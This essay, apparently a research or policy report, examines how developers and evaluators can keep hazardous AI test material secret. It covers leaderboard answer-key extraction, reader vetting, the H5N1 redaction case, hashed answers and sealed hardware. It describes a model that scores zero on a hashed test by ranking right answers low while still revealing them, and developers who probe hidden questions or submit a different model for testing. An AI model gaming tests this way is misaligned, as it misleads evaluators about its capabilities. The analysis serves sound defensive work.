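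She could do better still by changing many answers at once. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries at most 7.65 bits of information. The key holds 400 bits, so no strategy can guarantee recovering it in fewer than 53 submissions, but that minimum is far below 401. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that in one recent competition, 17 scores were enough to narrow the yes-or-no labels of 14 hidden cases from 16,384 possible patterns to two.

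Some tests report a loss, a score that also depends on how confident the model was in each answer, and this reveals much more. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that, for many common kinds of loss, a single score can be enough to recover every label, even when the operator adds a limited amount of noise. The attacker chooses confidence levels so that every possible set of labels gives a different score. Similarly, if someone holds at most one each of coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, a total of 5 can only be the 1 and the 4.

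An attacker who recovered the answer key to the developer's four-option questions would mainly spoil the test. With the key to hazardous questions, she could also learn which of her model's answers to trust.

The key can also leak without an attacker, because developers who keep whichever changes raise their score slowly fit their model to the hidden test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in AI reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged this risk.

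### Submission limits, rounding and noise

Limiting submissions is the easiest protection. With ten submissions, an attacker who changes one answer at a time learns seven or eight answers. No strategy can extract more than 76 of the answer key's 400 bits. The limit also restricts honest testers, who may want to try dozens of prompts or versions of a model but must choose ten.

The limit has to cover all accounts together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes an attacker who submits random guesses, reverses any that score below half, and combines them by majority vote. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items, the attacker's score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although she had learned nothing about the task. Someone with 1,000 accounts could do the same on a leaderboard that only restricts what a user can learn through each account.

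Rounding hides small changes. If the operator rounds to the nearest ten, 141 and 140 both become 140. An attacker with unlimited submissions can get around this by changing answers one at a time until the published score drops to 130, which shows that the true score has just fallen from 135 to 134. If she undoes the last change, the true score returns to 135, where losing a single point changes the published score. OpenSAFELY had a related problem with its patient counts. It used to hide counts of five or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five, so a published 5 had to be a 6 or a 7. *Updated output checking processes* raised the cut-off, and OpenSAFELY now hides counts of seven or fewer.

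Rounding a single model's score reduces its precision only slightly. A score of about 70% on 200 questions already has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Rounding to the nearest ten questions raises that to about 7. Rounding is a bigger problem when comparing two models on the same questions, since 136 and 144 correct answers would both be reported as 140.

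Differential privacy suits the job of adding noise to scores, because the operator now has to hide only a single entry in the answer key, which can change the number of correct answers by at most one. If the noise averages five questions, each score has an ε of 0.2. After ten scores the total is 2, and an attacker who began with a one-in-four guess at a particular answer could be at most 71% sure of it. After 401 scores the total is 80, which gives no protection, so the operator also needs to limit submissions. Noise widens the margin of error more than rounding does, from 6.4 to about 9.4 points. Someone other than the developer should generate the noise, and only once per score, or the developer could keep drawing until it got a flattering number.

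For a test of 200 questions, rounding scores and limiting submissions to ten is probably enough. Adding noise is worthwhile only if the operator has to allow many more submissions. Either way, people who decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold should use the exact score.

### A procedure for four kinds of output

Anyone who wants to remove output from the enclave first fills in a form, as researchers do at Statistics Netherlands. The form covers the output's purpose, the material it draws on and how it relates to earlier releases. The next step depends on the kind of output.

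When a test produces a score, the enclave's software accepts at most ten submissions to that test, counted across all accounts. It releases the rounded total with a margin of error, but not the marks for individual questions or the loss. This requires no new readers. An existing reader holds back any result that is itself hazardous, such as the developer's headline finding, until the safeguards work.

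**An example question.** The developer first offers a stand-in question. If only an original is suitable, two existing readers separately write down its worst realistic use and whether an outsider could find the same information in a day. Either reader can stop the release. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, example tasks would normally be public, but a question that reveals the order of the panels should not be released. Once a question is public, the developer removes it from the test.

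A critic who wants to show that the testers prompted the model clumsily can usually quote from the transcripts about the harmless box. If she needs a passage from an original transcript, a reader extracts the shortest one that supports her point and compares it with a register of everything already released. This check is needed because one extract might mention the left side of the box and another a falling pin, and together they would reveal the method. The Dutch practice of leaving this comparison to the researcher is too risky here, because she may not know what other people have taken out.

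For a written critique, the reviewer writes a version for the public and an annex that stays in the enclave. The reviewer can publish "Three of the 100 short answers are wrong, and the model lost marks on two of them" and explain in the annex which three and why. A checker who has already read the material looks only for hazardous sentences and does not judge whether the criticism is fair. Green and colleagues likewise advise enclaves to check for disclosure risk, not statistical quality. The separation matters more here because the developer may want to suppress the criticism. For the same reason, the checker should not work for the developer and should have to suggest a harmless wording for any sentence she stops. She also needs a deadline. HBS (2026), which handles health records in Northern Ireland, allows up to 20 working days for most final outputs, which is too long for a warning about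 a model that is already on sale. Statistics Netherlands checks a regular output within three working days.

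## Choosing and binding the readers

Output checkers can check only what a reviewer submits. No checker, login or camera can stop her from explaining the seventh panel to a friend two years later. In a privacy enclave, approving people and projects is one of several layers of protection, but when content is short enough to remember, the developer's main protection is its choice of readers and what they have promised.

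At low leak rates, vetting that halves the average reader's chance of leaking reduces the risk of a leak about as much as halving the number of readers. The effect of vetting is harder to verify, however, because a developer cannot measure how trustworthy its readers are.

### What enclave accreditation leaves out

The economist qualified for the Secure Research Service with a degree, a course and a signed declaration. These show that she can handle data competently and knows the rules, but they would not reveal a grudge or a large debt. Ritchie relies on vetting to exclude anyone who would smuggle results past the output checkers, but someone who planned to do this could meet every requirement if they had a statistics degree and seemed honest. This gap is tolerable in enclaves because the records a researcher remembers are seldom worth buying.

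Whoever vets readers of hazardous content has to ask harder questions: whether a person would gain from using or selling the content, whether somebody could put pressure on her through money, an employer or relatives abroad, and what she is likely to do in eight years, after two changes of job. No course can establish the last of these, which is a reason to stay in touch with readers after they finish.

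Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, lists the US, UK, Canada, Denmark and Israel as countries that vet researchers who want to work with dangerous pathogens, and suggests that a body controlling access to information could learn from them. The American record looks good. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), about 10,000 researchers worked with the most tightly regulated pathogens between 2004 and 2010, nobody reported a theft, and laboratories lost one shipment out of 3,412.

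That record is weaker evidence for a developer than it seems. A laboratory can count its vials, but a holder of hazardous knowledge cannot count the copies of a method in people's heads, so "no reported thefts" would mean much less for knowledge. Also, no one knows how many thefts there would have been without vetting.

Vetting also fails sometimes. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he took documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the documents revealed a lot about the agency's hacking and bulk surveillance but very little about its codebreaking, which is among its most tightly guarded secrets. One explanation is that the NSA limited what each employee could see, and this protected the codebreaking after vetting failed. But the journalists who received the documents also chose what to print, so the case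 is at most weak evidence that such limits work.

Screening for a rare trait turns away many honest people. Suppose that two of 200 applicants would leak, and that a background check catches half of the leakers but wrongly rejects one honest applicant in ten. It would exclude one leaker and about 20 honest experts. A developer that needs five readers can accept this loss if it has 200 applicants, but not if only a dozen people in the world understand the seventh panel. The developer's sharpest critics might also keep failing the check. Someone outside the developer should therefore make the decision and give rejected applicants a reason.

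Training also has to change. Enclave courses teach people not to publish small cells in tables, but a course for readers of the marking guide should also have them practise responding to a well-paid consulting offer that turns out to be about panels, and to a friendly colleague who has nearly guessed the answer. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, briefs its researchers on threats to the sensitive information they produce and regularly tells staff about malicious attempts to obtain it. Two of its staff, Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter, told the National Academies that enthusiasm for a project can make researchers overrate its benefits, while a lack of specific information makes them discount the risk. Readers who let something slip should be able to report it without punishment, as Ritchie recommends for researchers who recognise someone, because the developer can only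 respond to leaks it knows about.

### A duty that lasts as long as the hazard

An ordinary data agreement covers a particular project. The duty not to reveal anything about a data subject usually continues after the project closes, but almost everything else in the agreement ends, including the operator's contact with the researcher. The table compares this arrangement with the kind of duty a reader of hazardous content would need.

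| Term | Project-length data agreement | Lasting secrecy duty |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Use the data only for the approved project and identify nobody | Do not use the listed content or pass it on, even in other words |
| End date | Close of the project, for most terms | Publication of the content, or a written release |
| At the end of access | Return or destroy the files | Return the files and remain bound |
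| Later contact | Little or none | A yearly confirmation, and a report of any suspicious approach |
| Main penalty | Loss of access | Legal action, since a former reader has no access to lose |

Governments have long imposed duties of this kind. Americans sign a standard form before they see classified information, and it binds them until the government releases them in writing.

The agreement should list the protected items by number without restricting discussion of the general subject. A box-maker would rightly refuse to sign a promise never to discuss sliding panels. Experts may also know some of the answers already. Before opening the guide, a reader could write down what she knows about the seventh panel and leave the note in a sealed envelope, which would settle later disputes about where she learned it.

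The reader must still be free to criticise the test. Her duty of secrecy should cover the answer to question 61 but not her opinion that the test is worthless, and it should name an outside body to which she can report wrongdoing in full. Otherwise a developer could use a secrecy agreement to suppress a bad review.

A yearly signature is an easy way to keep in contact with readers. At the University of Chicago, researchers who work with the most dangerous pathogens sign a code of conduct every year, and the university's Joseph Kanabrocki told the National Academies that similar codes could be extended to sensitive information. For former readers, the developer could add questions about their current employer and whether anyone has asked them about the material. Five readers would fill out 50 short forms over ten years. If a reader stops replying, the developer will know to look for her, though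 she may have done nothing wrong.

None of this physically prevents a leak. The doctors who relayed examination questions to a preparation course had all signed a pledge, and their board could punish them because they still needed its certificate. A retired reviewer has less to fear. A court can do little about someone who wants to cause mass harm or has moved abroad, and paying damages doesn't make leaked information secret again. The duty of confidentiality works best on people who would otherwise be careless, who may well be most of those who leak.

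### Need to know

When ONS approves a project, it decides that the research is an appropriate use of the data. The economist can then browse thousands of records that she will soon forget. Under a need-to-know rule, a person sees only what their task requires, however trusted they are, so someone has to decide on access to each part of the material separately instead of approving the project once.

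For the puzzle-box package, that means dividing the review into jobs:

| Reviewer's job | Has to see | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Check the statistics | The mark for every question, by number | Questions, answers and elicitation method |
| Check whether the answers are right | Short-answer questions and their answers | Elicitation method and transcripts |
| Judge how hard the testers tried | Elicitation method, scores, and transcripts from the harmless box | Short answers |
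| Look for successes that the graders missed | Original transcripts and the answer key | Elicitation method |

If the developer divides the material among five readers so that each sees only the part they need, only one of them reads the elicitation method, or two if the developer wants a second opinion. The statistician learns nothing dangerous, so she needs only ordinary vetting, and the developer can let several statisticians read her part.

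A reviewer cannot ask for a document she doesn't know about, a weakness of the rule that project approval does not share. She needs an index of the whole package, written without hazardous details, and someone outside the developer she can appeal to when the developer refuses a request.

Small groups of readers also miss things. In discussions reported by the National Academies, some people suggested that two contested papers, on mousepox and botulinum toxin, had turned out to be less useful for misuse than they first seemed. That came to light only because a wide range of technical readers could examine them. Under a strict need-to-know rule, the papers might still be restricted, and everybody would still overestimate their danger.

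### Splitting the material

A holder can also divide a single document so that no reader sees all of it. Whether this helps depends on how useful each piece is on its own.

Suppose a secret is split into five pieces, and each reader has about a 1% chance over ten years of leaking everything she has seen. If one person reads all five pieces, the chance of a leak is 1%. If five people read one piece each, the chance that at least one piece leaks rises to about 5%, while the chance that all five leak falls to one in ten billion if the readers act independently. Readers seldom do, since they may share an employer or know each other socially, so the true chance of a complete leak is much higher. Splitting still helps a great deal when only the complete set is dangerous, but it increases the risk when every piece is dangerous by itself.

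Hazardous instructions often fall between these cases because some pieces are harder to find than others. Suppose the developer gives one reader the order of the first six panels and another the trick for the seventh. Beginners already manage the first six without help, so the second reader effectively holds the whole secret. As AI models improve at filling in missing steps, more pieces will be enough on their own to work out the rest. A designer should test a split by adding a reader who has not seen the other pieces, giving them one piece and a good model, and seeing how far they get.

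Some reviews also cannot be split between readers, because an expert who sees only half of a procedure cannot tell whether it contradicts the other half. Someone has to read the whole procedure, and it may as well be one of the people who wrote it.

Splitting the material between reviewers works better for findings. One reviewer can check scores for models labelled A to H while another checks how the testers set up each named model, so neither learns which model is the most dangerous. The second reviewer may still guess if one of the eight is well known to be stronger than the others.

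### The bird flu papers of 2011

The main historical test of need-to-know sharing involved two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had each created forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

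In autumn 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, but the details could help someone make such a virus. The board therefore advised the journals to publish the papers without those details. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely.

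The US government adopted the advice. *Nature* and *Science* agreed to it in principle, on condition that the government set up a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. The system had to restrict who could read the papers without using a physical reading room, and it had to be built in a few weeks.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They concluded that need-to-know sharing was impractical and that the public health benefits of publishing everything outweighed the risk. They wanted publication delayed by some months so that scientists could first explain the work and reassure the public about its safety. The meeting was hardly neutral, since most of the 22 were flu researchers and both Fouchier and Kawaoka were there to make their case. Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB, also attended and was reportedly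 disappointed.

Keim's board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm soon, because the mutations described did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne between mammals. They wrote that a paper containing instructions for making such a virus would have needed separate consideration. They also saw more value than before in helping officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that American secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six who voted against thought Fouchier's paper gave directly usable information. They doubted officials would benefit soon, since existing surveillance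 was badly equipped to catch such a strain before it spread.

The board's disagreement in these votes was about how dangerous the papers were, though people sometimes remember the votes as a verdict on restricted sharing. The majority and the minority both wrote that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The board expected new results "in the very near future" that should go only to those with a legitimate need to know, and urged the government to build a mechanism quickly.

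Meanwhile the Dutch government had treated Fouchier's paper as an export. Harris recounts that it barred him from sending the manuscript to the American journal until he applied for a licence, which he received.

In 2012 *Nature*'s editors decided as a general policy not to redact key findings or send them only to selected people. When Philip Campbell of *Nature* explained the decision to the National Academies in 2016, he asked who would hold the data, what criteria would determine who could see it, how it would later become accessible, and how a university or a public health laboratory could keep it confidential. He added that other scientists cannot check or build on a paper whose methods are missing. In 2015 and 2016 *Nature* had six papers that seemed to need a technical assessment of their risks, and rejected none of them on those grounds.

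### Why need-to-know sharing failed for H5N1

Campbell's questions about custody and criteria are administrative, so a government can answer them by appointing a body with a budget and written rules. Nobody had done so when the papers arrived. Bruce Alberts, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, later called for an international system that would decide who could have such information.

American export rules exempt information from fundamental research, but only if the researchers publish it and share it broadly. Harris explains that redacting a paper can remove the exemption. An American scientist might therefore need a licence to send the redacted paragraph to a colleague in Rotterdam, although she could have published it without one. Harris sees some merit in this, because a licence application gives officials an orderly way to decide who should receive a finding. But the lawyers Kimberly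 Strosnider and Doron Hindin told the National Academies that export controls do not cover exchanges between US citizens inside the country, so licensing guards against only some of the people who might misuse the information.

Better administration would not have removed the other obstacles, which came from the way knowledge spreads. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright said in February 2012 that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Researchers also describe unpublished work in funding applications, emails and conference talks. Both teams had used well-known techniques, as NSABB noted, so a competent laboratory that learned the experiment was possible could try to repeat it.

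| Obstacle in 2012 | Nature of the problem | Does it apply to a small AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to hold the full papers | Logistics | No, if the developer or an institute holds the material |
| No criteria for admitting readers | Logistics | Yes, but only for a few people |
| Export licences | Law | Yes, if readers work in different countries |
| Countries' fear of losing access to health information | Politics | Less, unless the evaluation helps others to defend themselves |
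| Many specialists had seen the papers | Spread of knowledge | Only if staff circulate drafts before binding the readers |
| Others could repeat the experiment | Spread of knowledge | Yes, for findings that other developers could reach |

Audience size explains much of the difference. NSABB wanted to reach researchers and health officials around the world. If that meant 1,000 people, and each had a 0.01% chance of leaking per year (a tenth of the illustrative rate used for evaluation readers), the chance of at least one leak over ten years would be 63%. For five evaluation reviewers at the same rate, it would be 0.5%. The failure in 2012 is therefore strong evidence against confidential sharing with a whole profession, but much weaker evidence against a reading room for five people.

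Redaction has worked on a smaller scale. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles about a new type of botulinum toxin after the authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence, a long string of letters that few people could memorize. But when another journal rejected a paper about making the smallpox virus harder to detect because it could not agree on redactions with the author, the author published it elsewhere.

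David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, proposed to the National Academies a system that would get hazardous findings quickly to the people who could reduce the danger, slow everyone else's access to them, and release them once the danger had passed. He thought that trying to prevent their spread entirely was an "inevitably failing effort". On this view, the end date of a reader's secrecy duty should depend on progress with a defence.

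### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

AI developers faced a similar decision in 2026 about weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

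The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their own methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They told the public that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

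They publish some results of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped other researchers without giving thieves an attack they could use.

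VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks began in the summer and stayed secret for a while. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

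This secret was easier to keep than the one in the bird flu papers because most defenders could act without learning it. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An engineer can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it, whereas health officials in 2012 wanted to know the mutations so that they could look for them. A developer that finds something dangerous should therefore ask early whether it can share the remedy without revealing the finding.

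Published remedies can still give clues to a withheld discovery. The NSA's guidance listed methods that operators should remove, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Another cryptographer, Bruce Schneier, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, at least in the technical sense of the word. Neither claim is confirmed. If Schneier's source was right and had been told in confidence, the most important withheld detail leaked by word of mouth within days of the first announcement.

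Secrecy also let rumours spread. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to silence, and that anyone who speaks out risks losing access to information about the biggest event of their career. This penalty is effective, but it also silenced the people best placed to correct mistakes. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. People who hold a dangerous finding would do better to agree the public wording with their readers at the start, including which false rumours the readers may deny.

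Reports conflict on what the government asked for. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story that the NSA asked both companies to halt the work and confine any further research to a small, dedicated team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company paused. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement announced no pause.

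Limiting the work to a small team would apply need to know to the people who make the discoveries as well as to those who review them. Fewer employees could leak a method, but the risk from hackers would be no lower. The officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, and *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers.

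Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes any slowing of the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But it argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts so far support her, since two companies found weaknesses separately.

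Her point means that any choice of readers can achieve only so much. Suppose an outsider has a 20% chance of discovering the same thing within a year. At the illustrative leak rate, cutting the readers from forty to five lowers the chance that the secret gets out that year, by leak or rediscovery, from about 23% to about 20%. If the chance of rediscovery is only 0.1%, the same cut lowers the total from 4% to 0.6%. Strict limits on readers are therefore most valuable for content that nobody else is close to finding, such as an expert's unpublished marking guide.

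Where others are likely to rediscover a finding, as with the model's new way round the seventh panel, secrecy mainly allows time for a fix. The developer should decide how to use that time before it binds any reader to secrecy. It should also test whether each new open-weight model finds the same route unaided, because a reader's silence serves little purpose once anyone can download a model that explains the route.

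## Testing models without anyone reading the material

Some checks on an evaluation need no new readers. If an outsider wants to know how a model scores on the developer's 200 four-option questions, a computer can put the questions to the model, mark the replies and send her only the total. She learns nothing dangerous, so it matters much less who she is and what agreements she has signed.

### Sending the program to the data

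Health researchers in England already work this way on OpenSAFELY. They write their analyses on their own computers using dummy data, invented records with the same columns and formats as the real ones. When a program runs without errors, they submit it, and the platform runs it on the real records. They see summary results but never a patient's record. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the same approach for dangerous pathogen data, and note that some enclaves publicly log every job that runs on real data.

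Remote execution carries over to hazardous content better than any other data enclave control because it keeps the material from the researcher as well as the public.

In an evaluation, the model is sent to whoever holds the hidden questions. A program on the holder's computer gives the model each question, marks the replies and releases a score. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, and a second model can mark free text, as in the AILuminate safety test. In that test, specialised models identify replies that break the test's rules and a summary report presents the findings, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. The approach also suits other secret material. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a demonstration in which outside evaluators queried an unpublished training dataset without direct access to it.

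The holder still has to limit submissions, since repeated scores can reveal both the answer key and the questions. A hostile developer could build a model that answers properly only when a question contains the word "pin", and its score would show roughly how common the word is. The developer would learn little from ten rounded scores, but with unlimited submissions it could search the questions word by word.

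A bigger obstacle is that developers rarely want to hand over their models. The holder can download an open-weight model and test it in private. With a closed model, the holder normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret. One way around this is to publish the questions and scramble the answers. Another is to put the questions and the model into a machine that neither side can look inside.

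### Hashed answers

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string. Websites store passwords this way, so that they can check a password without keeping a readable copy. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied the idea to answer keys:

1. Several experts each write questions with one exact answer. They combine each answer with its question, run the result through a deliberately slow hash function, and send an auditor the questions and the hashes.
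2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A developer runs its model on the questions, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

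Each expert combines the answer with the question, which serves as a salt, before hashing it. The same answer therefore produces a different hash for every question, and an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashed answers for the whole test. The auditor never learns the answers. The experts do read one another's questions, but they all know the subject already.

Each answer needs a single exact wording, because "left" and "to the left" produce unrelated hashes. Bricman suggests asking for something like the standard name of a chemical. Answers also have to be hard to guess, which rules out most of the puzzle-box test. The developer could shorten "Tilt the box to the left until a pin drops" to "left", but an attacker would only need to try a few directions. An attacker could also recover the entire key for the 200 four-option questions with at most three guesses per question.

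To slow down guessing, Bricman proposes settings at which an ordinary processor core computes about one hash a minute. The table shows how long an attacker would need at that speed.

| What the attacker tries | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates for one question | About 7 days | 10 minutes |
| A model's 20 best guesses for one question | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| A model's 20 best guesses for each of 100 questions | 33 hours | 2 minutes |

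Even in the first row, 10,000 guesses would cost only about $8, at an illustrative price of five cents per core per hour. A slower hash function would help little, because it would delay honest testers by the same factor. An attacker who tries 20 guesses per question does 20 times the work of an honest tester, however slow the function is.

A model can look harmless on such a test and still help someone crack it. If the model always ranks the right answer fifteenth, it scores zero, but its user can recover every answer by trying its top fifteen guesses for each question. Bricman foresaw this attack and replied that attackers may have easier ways to get the knowledge, and that a model that ranks the right answer highly already contains that knowledge to some extent.

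Both replies are reasonable, but they understate the value of confirmation. Suppose a 2026 model gets 80 of 100 hashed questions right at the first attempt. After 100 minutes on one core, its user knows which 80. If the other answers are among the model's next 20 guesses, the user has them all within another seven hours. The protection weakens each year, because better models need fewer guesses and nobody can withdraw the published hashes. A developer should therefore publish hashes only of answers that it could tolerate becoming public within a year or two.

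Developers now routinely train models on rewards that record only whether an answer is right, which weakens another of Bricman's arguments, that all-or-nothing marking would make it hard to train a model on a hashed test. The slow hash would still delay such training, except for someone who had already recovered the answers.

The questions stay visible, so anyone can read that the sixth panel has moved and the seventh has not. Bricman acknowledges that this could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and suggests adding less sensitive questions as false leads. These would make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concerned the dangerous subject, a model could score 90% while missing every question on that subject, or score 10% by getting only those questions right.

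Finally, a developer can lie about its score. In principle it could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that it ran the stated model on the stated questions and reveal nothing else. But cryptographic methods for running large models privately are still very slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that they take hundreds of seconds for each token, or fragment of a word. Even at 100 seconds a token, 200 answers of 100 tokens each would take 23 days.

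### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware does a similar job much faster, at the price of trusting whoever made it. It is a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. A typical test would go like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer vouches publicly for the matching key that outsiders use to check signatures.
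2. When the machine starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything in the protected memory. Someone who inspects the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded. The question-holder and the model's developer each compare this with the hash of the program they agreed to run.
4. If it matches, they send in the questions and the model through encrypted channels.
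5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down. The key to the memory disappears with it.

The machine can issue a certificate with the result. The certificate proves that a particular program produced that result from a particular input, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) expresses as Output = Program(Input). This helps guard against a developer who might invent a score.

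*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a public record built around these certificates. The system releases one overall result, with a certificate that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone who later uses the model through sealed hardware can check that it is the one that was tested, so a developer cannot submit a safer model for testing and sell a different one.

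They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three public benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model. The runs cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Sealing the machine accounted for only a factor of 2.2. The rest came from using general-purpose processors, because the sealed hardware they chose did not support graphics processors. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5% on newer chips that do.

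The prototype's accuracy matters more for tests of dangerous capabilities. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A developer that tests a compressed copy could therefore underestimate what its full model can do, even with a genuine certificate.

### Two pilots with developers

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried the process with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test code against mock versions of the model and the questions, much as OpenSAFELY's users write theirs against dummy data. Anthropic and AISI then reviewed and approved the code. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither the model nor the data was secret. The whole process took 28 minutes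 with everyone on a call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The first test in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret took place in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google wanted to show that its model had not seen the questions in advance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. The Institute used its own prompts, and AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts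 nor the responses.

The arrangement hid the prompts from Google, but AVERI's staff still decrypted the model's replies and graded them. For no one on either side to read the material, the evaluator would have to let a program grade the replies inside the machine and release only the total score.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the pilot's security. They had planned to let Google hide parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Google's code to fit proved too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm what it contained, and Google's own services checked and signed the certificate.

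The last point is awkward because Google also owned the model and the cloud. Sealed hardware protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. The operator usually has no stake in the test, but here it was the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test and complete it, but weaker evidence that the questions would have stayed secret if Google had been determined to get them. Anyone holding dangerous questions should insist on a cloud company unconnected with the developer.

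Sealed hardware also has physical weaknesses. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists attacks that infer secrets from timing or from the parts of memory that a program touches. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that outsiders can choose which certificate to trust, but they concede that this makes secrecy worse, because one compromised machine is enough to leak everything. Bloomfield and colleagues write that using sealed hardware to mask sensitive data durably during research is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

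### AI reviewers that forget

A score cannot show whether the marking guide is right. Checking the guide requires reading it, and a human reader will remember it. An AI model inside sealed hardware could read the guide, output an assessment and then lose all record of the contents.

The idea comes from economics. An inventor who wants to sell a secret has to reveal it before a buyer will pay, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into sealed hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the machine releases the invention and the payment; otherwise it deletes the session, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal. Schlegel and Sun extend the theory with an imaginary pill that lets people choose what to forget. They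 find that some trades become possible only when a buyer can credibly promise to forget, which a real person cannot do.

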